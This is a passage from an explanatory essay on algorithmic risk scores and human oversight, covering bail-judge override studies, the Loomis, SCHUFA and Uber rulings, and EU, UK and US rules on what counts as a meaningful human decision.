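- whether another charge was pending at the time
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- earlier sentences to jail or prison

The first two risks each get a score from 1 to 6, and the third gets a yes or no. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

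Suppose the police arrest Daniel, who is 24, for stealing a bicycle. He missed two court dates last year, which raises his score. His lawyer tells the judge that the court sent both notices to a flat he had already left, and that he now lives with his sister, who will drive him to court. The prosecutor replies that the bicycle belongs to a former girlfriend who is afraid of him. The score's nine factors include nothing that the two lawyers said. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* explains that a judge also considers both lawyers' arguments and the person's circumstances. Some of that information supports releasing Daniel and some counts against it, and the judge may still give it the wrong weight.

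The tool also predicts arrests and missed court dates, which are only proxies for crime and flight. An arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and a defendant who missed the bus to court counts the same as one who fled the state.

### The selective-labels problem

Researchers can't find out whether judges improve on a risk score simply by counting the mistakes of each, because nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem* because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

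Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also release 80 people, including 70 of those the judge released, 8 of whom miss court or reoffend. The judge jailed the other 10, so we can't observe what they would have done if released.

| What the 10 people in jail would have done | Misconduct among the algorithm's 80 |
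|---|---|
| All behave | 8, or 10% |
| 4 miss court or offend | 12, or 15% |
| All miss court or offend | 18, or 22.5% |

The algorithm could be much better than the judge or much worse, and her records can't show which. She may have jailed the 10 defendants because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so they might not have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. A comparison that assumes they would have rules out the knowledge it is supposed to test.

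The Public Safety Assessment's developers collected 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half of them, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. In the other cases, the defendant had been in jail or the data were incomplete.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between judges to get around part of the problem that nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It covers more than half a million cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013, where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Since both see similar people, the researchers can have an algorithm pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining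 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers know how they behaved.

The algorithm was a machine-learning model trained on earlier cases. In one simulation, replacing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's reduced failures to return to court by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced the share in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to return. Failure to return was the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers found that the algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

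These results are for an algorithm that decides alone, and they depend partly on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In practice, courts give the score to a judge who can reject it, so researchers need to test separately whether the judge's overrides improve decisions.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) provides that test. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings. The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

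A judge may override the tool only because she would rather release more people, which isn't an error of prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the defendants released by judge $j$ who missed court or were arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is what that share would have been if the judge had released the same number of people in order of the tool's scores, lowest first. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge did worse than the tool.

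To estimate $M_{s(j)}$, the researchers had to work out how everyone below a given score would have behaved if released, including those in jail. For each such group, they plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct of the people released, and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. Some judges released nearly everybody, so the line didn't have to extend far.

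About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, so a focus on preventing the worst crimes does not explain the judges' performance.

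Without the extended lines, the share of judges who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how well or badly one assumes everyone in jail would have behaved. Surprisingly, the lines imply a lower misconduct rate if judges released everyone (14.7%) than among the 83% of defendants who did go free (15.9%). For both figures to hold, the people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. Another way of drawing the line implies about 2%, which is hard to believe of a group that judges chose to jail. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the people in jail may have been about as risky as those released, but even then the judges would have chosen no better than chance.

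These judges also had little of the context that might justify an override. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. Daniel's lawyer would have explained the old address only after the judge had decided. The report did contain some facts that the tool ignored, such as details of the charge, the defendant's home and any concerns of the pretrial officer who prepared it. The study is therefore good evidence about overrides based on a written report, but weaker evidence about what judges could learn from hearing the defendant and the lawyers.

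### Useful private information and noise

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. This was probably not luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics. The one background difference that stood out was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

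For such comparisons, Angelova and colleagues used a broader group than the best 10% of judges. They counted a judge as better than the tool unless the estimated probability that she did worse was 90% or higher, so the group probably includes some judges who were slightly worse.

Economists use the term *private information* for facts that the judge has and the algorithm doesn't, such as Daniel's change of address. A judge who reacts to such facts may improve the decision or only make it less consistent. To tell which, researchers can train a second algorithm to predict a judge's decisions from the recorded facts. This "predicted judge" reflects her usual habits but not her private information or bad moods. If the real judge makes better decisions than the predicted one, whatever she adds is useful on balance.

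In New York, the predicted judge did better than the real ones, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as a signal. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better judges outperformed their predicted versions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Since both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, the difference seems to come from how they handled everything else.

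Angelova and colleagues found several likely sources of noise in judges' decisions. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to serious concerns noted by the pretrial officer. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent offence while awaiting another trial, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct, although the earlier case had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. Meehl feared this mistake, in which people treat an ordinary fact as a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies overriding a prediction.

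In a survey, the better judges said they cared more about a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as counselling or treatment. These are correlations, and teaching the weaker judges to ask about finances might not improve their predictions. But a judge who knows that a defendant has $40 at least knows that bail of $500 will keep him in jail.

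### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report results that are more favourable to human judgement. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly determined in which cases the judge would see the PSA scores and recommendation. The choice was between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

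| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Only the PSA chose cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the share of cases in which the judge's decision matched it from about 70% to 76%, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. A decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again.

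The selective-labels problem seems to make the first kind of error impossible to count. Random assignment gets around this. Let $p$ be the share of defendants who would be arrested again on a signature bond, which should be about the same in both groups. The share who get unnecessary cash bail ($FP$, for false positive) is everyone who would have behaved, minus those who got a signature bond and did behave ($TN$, for true negative):

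$$FP = (1 - p) - TN$$

Nobody knows $p$, but it disappears when one group is subtracted from the other:

$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}$$

Both terms on the right are in the records. The researchers can therefore tell whether showing the score changed the number of people who got unnecessary bail, though not what that number was.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. But where the judge and the PSA agreed, both were right or both were wrong, and where only the PSA recommended cash bail, the researchers could see how the defendant behaved without it. The only unknown outcomes that affect the comparison are in the last row of the table. The researchers calculated a range for the PSA's performance by assuming the best and then the worst about those cases. Across that whole range, the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash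 bail than the judge imposed, with no clear reduction in the other kind of error. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judge. It is now old and received only the PSA's inputs, so the result is weak evidence about how a current model would do with the whole file.

The Wisconsin result does not necessarily contradict what Angelova and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Wisconsin cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A stricter policy will usually impose more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. The Wisconsin result therefore partly reflects the cut-off the county chose, and a more lenient one might have brought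 the PSA much closer to the judge.

### Recommendations, blame and unequal leniency

A recommendation can influence a judge even if it tells her nothing new. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges were already receiving risk scores. According to *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023), a newsletter summary of the research, judges began receiving recommendations as well as scores in June 2011, but only for cases with scores below a cut-off. Cases just above and below the cut-off are much alike, so a change on only one side is probably due to the recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

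Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a robbery, the judge can say that she followed the official advice. She needs this protection less when she jails someone, because nobody can prove that the person would have behaved. The selective-labels problem thus gives judges a reason to be cautious and makes their caution hard to evaluate.

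Elections seem to strengthen this incentive. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the tool more often did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

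Overrides also affect who benefits from a lenient recommendation. In an earlier paper on the Kentucky reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also responded more to the reform, so white defendants gained more from it. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool would have, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

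### State v. Loomis and the aims of sentencing

The best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerned a prison sentence, not pretrial release. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while he said he drove it only afterwards. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis argued that this violated his right to *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because he couldn't challenge a formula the company kept secret and because the tool took his gender into account.

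The court rejected his argument 7–0, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. It found no violation because the sentencing judge had also relied on independent factors. But it ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. One of these weaknesses was that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated COMPAS for its own population, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

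The law review note *Algorithmic Injustice* and other critiques argue that the ruling failed to protect defendants. The ruling relies heavily on the judge to treat the score as one consideration among several, and outsiders can't easily tell whether she has. A judge who has seen the words "high risk" can sincerely list independent reasons for a long sentence without knowing how much the score influenced her. Studies of automation bias give some reason to worry about this, although the bail studies suggest that judges are quite willing to ignore a score.

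Overrides at sentencing are also harder to evaluate, as Virginia's experience shows. The state gives judges a risk score for people convicted of certain non-violent offences, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores led to longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who get high scores because young people reoffend more.

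Those overrides look like errors if the aim is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The judges and the software both used the defendant's age, but for different purposes, so making the software more accurate would not remove the conflict.

### How much risk justifies jail

Bail judges can't use that defence as easily. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is reasonable to evaluate them by how well they predict it. But even a perfectly calibrated prediction doesn't determine how high the risk must be before a judge should jail someone.

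Let $\ell$ be the harm of jailing a person who would have behaved, divided by the harm of releasing one who doesn't. If a defendant has a probability $p$ of misconduct, release has an expected cost of $p$ and jail has an expected cost of $(1-p)\ell$. Jail is then the less harmful choice only if

$$p > \frac{\ell}{1+\ell}$$

The risk threshold for detention is 50% if wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, and 75% if wrongful detention is three times as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied a similar ratio for cash bail in Wisconsin. The judge alone was clearly preferable to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone if imposing unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to impose it when needed. The result was unclear at lower ratios, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested.

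The figures from the mid-Atlantic city imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the tool's recommendation committed misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. Jailing a similar group would detain about five people who would have behaved for every two who wouldn't. The tool may well have identified the riskiest defendants correctly, but jailing them all would be right only if a wrongful detention were less than about 0.4 times as bad as a case of misconduct. That does not appear to be true on Angelova and colleagues' estimates, which put the cost at about $30,000 for each person detained and about $9,000 for each case of misconduct. The second figure is deliberately low because it uses the cheapest crime in each category, and a judge who fears a murder will reasonably use a higher one.

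The formula also treats the risk as fixed, whereas a judge can sometimes reduce it. If Daniel missed his court dates because the notices went to the wrong flat, the court can correct his address and text him the day before a hearing. If his former girlfriend has good reason to be afraid, the judge can order him to stay away from her, or decide that an order isn't enough. To make these decisions, the judge has to find out why he missed court and what happened between him and the owner of the bicycle, which would take longer than a five-minute hearing.

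## The SCHUFA judgment and the legal test of a human decision

Under American law, a judge who sets bail after seeing a risk score has made the decision herself, however much the score influenced her. In *Loomis*, it was enough that the sentencing judge also had independent reasons for the sentence. European law restricts decisions that no person really makes, so its courts have had to work out how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human. The leading case, *SCHUFA*, began when a woman in Germany was refused a loan.

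### Who refused the loan

A lender turned down the woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness for banks and other firms. SCHUFA's score estimates how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. The company assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. Gordon Allport objected to this kind of inference.

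OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The lender could have replied that it had relied on a score it could not explain.

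In 2020 the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law for national courts, whether calculating the score was already a decision about her.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The answer determined whether SCHUFA had to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. This article gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, and it applies if three conditions are met:

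- There is a decision about the person.
- The decision is "based solely on automated processing". This includes *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict such things as someone's reliability or economic situation.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

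A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a person make each decision, in which case Article 22 doesn't apply, or it can automate the decisions under one of the exceptions and have a person review those that applicants contest.

### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The judges went through the three conditions in turn:

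1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and includes other measures with significant effects. The judges considered this broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically from personal data, which is profiling.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly, even though another company sends the refusal.

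The Court concluded that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person scored.

The judges were also concerned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have that duty but would generally lack the information to fulfil it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company breaks it even if nobody complains.

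The judgment didn't settle whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. A provision of German law on credit scoring might authorise what SCHUFA did, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was valid, partly because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

The court also didn't specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. Refusing almost everyone with a low score is clearly enough, but a bank that refuses 70% of them might or might not meet the test. The same score could even be a decision at one bank and only information at another, where officers examine each file. SCHUFA can't easily tell which it is. This is awkward for the agency, but it's also a reason to find out how its customers use its scores.

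### The right to an explanation

OQ knew her score but not what it was based on, a problem that an Austrian case dealt with in more detail. A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. It said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

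An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers so she could check the calculation.

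The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, though a rather different explanation from the one the expert had in mind. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not sufficient, because most people couldn't understand it. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

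An explanation of this kind can reveal missing context as well as wrong data. If CK learned that a recent change of address had lowered her score, she could explain why she moved. According to the judges, the right exists so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without knowing the reasons. Lucia didn't know the reasons and had to guess which Instagram post had made her lose her account.

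The Court ruled that when giving a person access would reveal a trade secret, the company must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

### Uber's risk team

The SCHUFA judgment concerns a score that passes from one company to another. In the Uber case, one company had both the software and the staff who were supposed to check it, so the dispute was about what the staff had contributed to the decisions. Four drivers sued after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

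Uber argued that people had made the decisions. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then took the final step. Uber's internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond what the software had found.

A lower court had accepted Uber's reviews, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or given them a chance to respond. Fountain Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

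The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. His was the only one of the four cases in which Uber demonstrably gave the driver a chance to add information the software didn't have, though this doesn't show that the interview made the decision more accurate. Two employees reviewing only the data the software used would have been in much the same position as Google's moderators.

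The ruling also shows that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did in the individual case, not just written instructions to look at all the facts. Ofqual's argument that officers at the exam boards could refuse to sign off the results might have faced similar difficulties.

The court also required Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions, and rejected its claim that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

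WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in a linked case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. The court treated these as automated decisions too. Low-quality journeys can cost a driver a lot of income over a year even if no single one matters much, so a company can make a significant decision about someone without closing their account.

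### The Dutch fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when the French authority received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

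The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch authority's finding that Uber's software temporarily closed accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently closed those of drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. It treated even the temporary closures as significant because drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

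Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press (*Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026) that the authority had examined policies Uber dropped years ago and that its current system includes human review. In a news report carried by Euronext, Uber also denied ever automating permanent closures and called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had closed only 126 accounts in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine, however, covers several years and includes temporary closures. The dispute over permanent closures is partly factual, and Uber's records should show whether a person examined those 126 cases.

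### Tests in Britain and the United States

The GDPR doesn't explain when a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture doesn't count. British and American rules use similar language but attach different consequences to it.

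| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person must know and do | What the person must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and European guidelines | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Be competent to judge the case and consider all relevant data | The decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and regulator's guidance | The same | Interpret the recommendation and weigh it against the data and other factors | The decision |
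| California's privacy rules | Loans, housing, education, employment, pay and healthcare | Know how to interpret the output, and analyse it along with other relevant information | The decision |
| US memorandum on federal agencies | Those with significant effects on rights or safety where AI output is a principal basis | Have enough training to interpret the output and act on it | The outcome, through intervention or an appeal where appropriate |

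Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. The 2025 Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could rule out quick approvals or declare them sufficient.

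More significantly, British companies no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. They may automate a decision if they inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. A British lender can therefore usually refuse a loan automatically, while a German one must first show that an exception applies. Much of the British applicant's protection depends on the quality of the human intervention she can request.

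The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They should have real influence on the result and consider factors beyond the system's inputs. The last requirement does the most to correct for missing context, because a reviewer who studies only the inputs, however thoroughly, may never learn why someone's income fell.

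California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses that use it to replace or substantially replace human decision-making on significant matters, with compliance due from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must tell people in advance, explain its use of the technology on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

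The rules leave a large gap in lending because California's privacy law exempts personal information already covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. Federal law entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, but not to a human decision. In September 2026, California also adopted a law on firing workers by AI alone.

The federal memorandum, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to government agencies, not private companies. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their effects, train the people who use them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should also have access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

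The label can apply even if an official makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid these duties by adding someone to approve the outputs. In this respect, "principal basis" resembles "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment. But under the GDPR and the Californian rules, a company escapes the restrictions altogether if its human involvement is sufficient. This encourages companies to give reviewers real work, but also to exaggerate what those reviewers do.

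### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 14, the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

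- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that buys scoring software therefore can't leave oversight entirely to the software company. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

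Lenders don't yet have to comply with the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and most other separate systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in the spring that the European Parliament and the member states wanted these fixed dates, whereas the European Commission had proposed a conditional delay.

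In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. They argue that the Act places this duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address the system's design and the setting in which people use it, although both can cause the bias. They also think the requirement will be hard to enforce. An authority can check whether a manual contains a warning, but it can hardly establish what an officer was aware of when she confirmed a score. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for it.

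The trial with physicians in Pakistan supports their doubts about awareness, since even people trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when some of the advice was wrong. The deployer's duty to provide competent, well-supported staff answers part of the criticism, because an authority could read it as covering workload. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each case or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A standard could require that measurement, which would be easier to enforce than awareness.

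### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. The existing text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The proposed text would instead list when companies may make such decisions. This part of the proposal may make little practical difference, because the Court of Justice already reads the right as a prohibition with exceptions.

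The change to the contract exception matters more. European regulators consider an automated decision not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, so a bank whose officers could decide on loans themselves may have trouble using this exception. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. People would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

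In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. She seems right about companies that have designed their services without staff. But the Commission's wording would also give companies more certainty, and some might stop paying people to approve scores they hardly look at.

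The proposal is not yet law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies in the meantime, and the final text could differ from the Commission's.

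### An officer with 400 files a day

Suppose Hanna, a self-employed upholsterer, asks a bank for €8,000 to replace the heating in her house. The bank's own software gives her a score of 44, below the cut-off of 50. She would have passed if her income had not fallen by half while she was on parental leave from March to August last year. Her income has since returned to its earlier level. The bank statements in her file show the parental allowance, but the officer's screen shows only the score, the words "unstable income" and a button to confirm the refusal.

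The officer confirms or rejects 400 scores in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds if he takes no breaks. He may override a score, but he must then justify the override in writing, and his manager gets a weekly list of his overrides.

Under the GDPR, the officer's approval would probably not count as human involvement, so the bank would need one of the exceptions. He has the authority to change the result, but he doesn't consider the relevant data, and nobody has asked Hanna about her income. The British test would probably give the same result, though automation would then be lawful as long as Hanna could obtain a proper review. In California his approval wouldn't count either, because he doesn't analyse any information besides the score, but the exemption for financial data might cover the loan. If the lender were an American federal agency, his involvement would not remove the agency's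 duties. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the bank would also have to show that he had the training, authority and support to oversee the system.

A bank's reviewer can often depart from the score and still refuse almost everyone who scores low. Suppose 100 of the day's 400 applicants score below the cut-off, and he approves 3 of them. He also refuses 60 of the 300 above it, mostly because documents are missing. The bank can truthfully say in its defence that he departs from the score in 63 of 400 cases, or about 16%. But the 60 extra refusals don't help anyone whose score was wrongly low. A low score still leads to refusal 97% of the time, and the Court of Justice relied on this kind of figure in the SCHUFA case.

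Even the 97% doesn't prove that he is careless, since an officer who studied every file might nearly always agree with a good score. The bank could test his review by adding a prepared file like Hanna's to his work each day. If he noticed the parental leave in only 4 of 40 such files, his review would be failing, whatever his formal authority.

To make the review real, the bank could have officers spend ten minutes on each of the 100 low scores and 20 seconds on each of the others. That would take 1,100 minutes a day, which would require about 2.3 officers instead of one. In ten minutes, an officer could read Hanna's statements and perhaps telephone her.

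If the contract exception applied, the bank could instead refuse the 100 automatically and review only the refusals that applicants contested. If 15 applicants objected and each review took half an hour, one officer could do the work in seven and a half hours. But whether a review helps Hanna depends on what the bank tells her. "Unstable income" might be too vague a reason to help someone who is self-employed. If the bank told her that she would have passed without the fall in income between March and August, she would know to mention the parental leave.

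## Arguments for a right to a human decision, and the objections

European law gives people a limited right not to face a decision that no person has really made. Whether they should have this right is a moral question that the studies of bail judges and child-protection workers can't settle alone. Some defenders of this right think an institution owes people a human decision even if a machine would be more accurate.

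A right to a human decision must mean more than a right to some human involvement, because every automated decision involves people. They choose what a system predicts, which data it learns from and where the cut-off lies. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, therefore takes the right to mean that a person must judge the individual case after the software has classified it. Marta, the applicant whom the housing association refused over five months of unpaid rent, would presumably want this right, but Huq ends up rejecting it.

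### Individual justice

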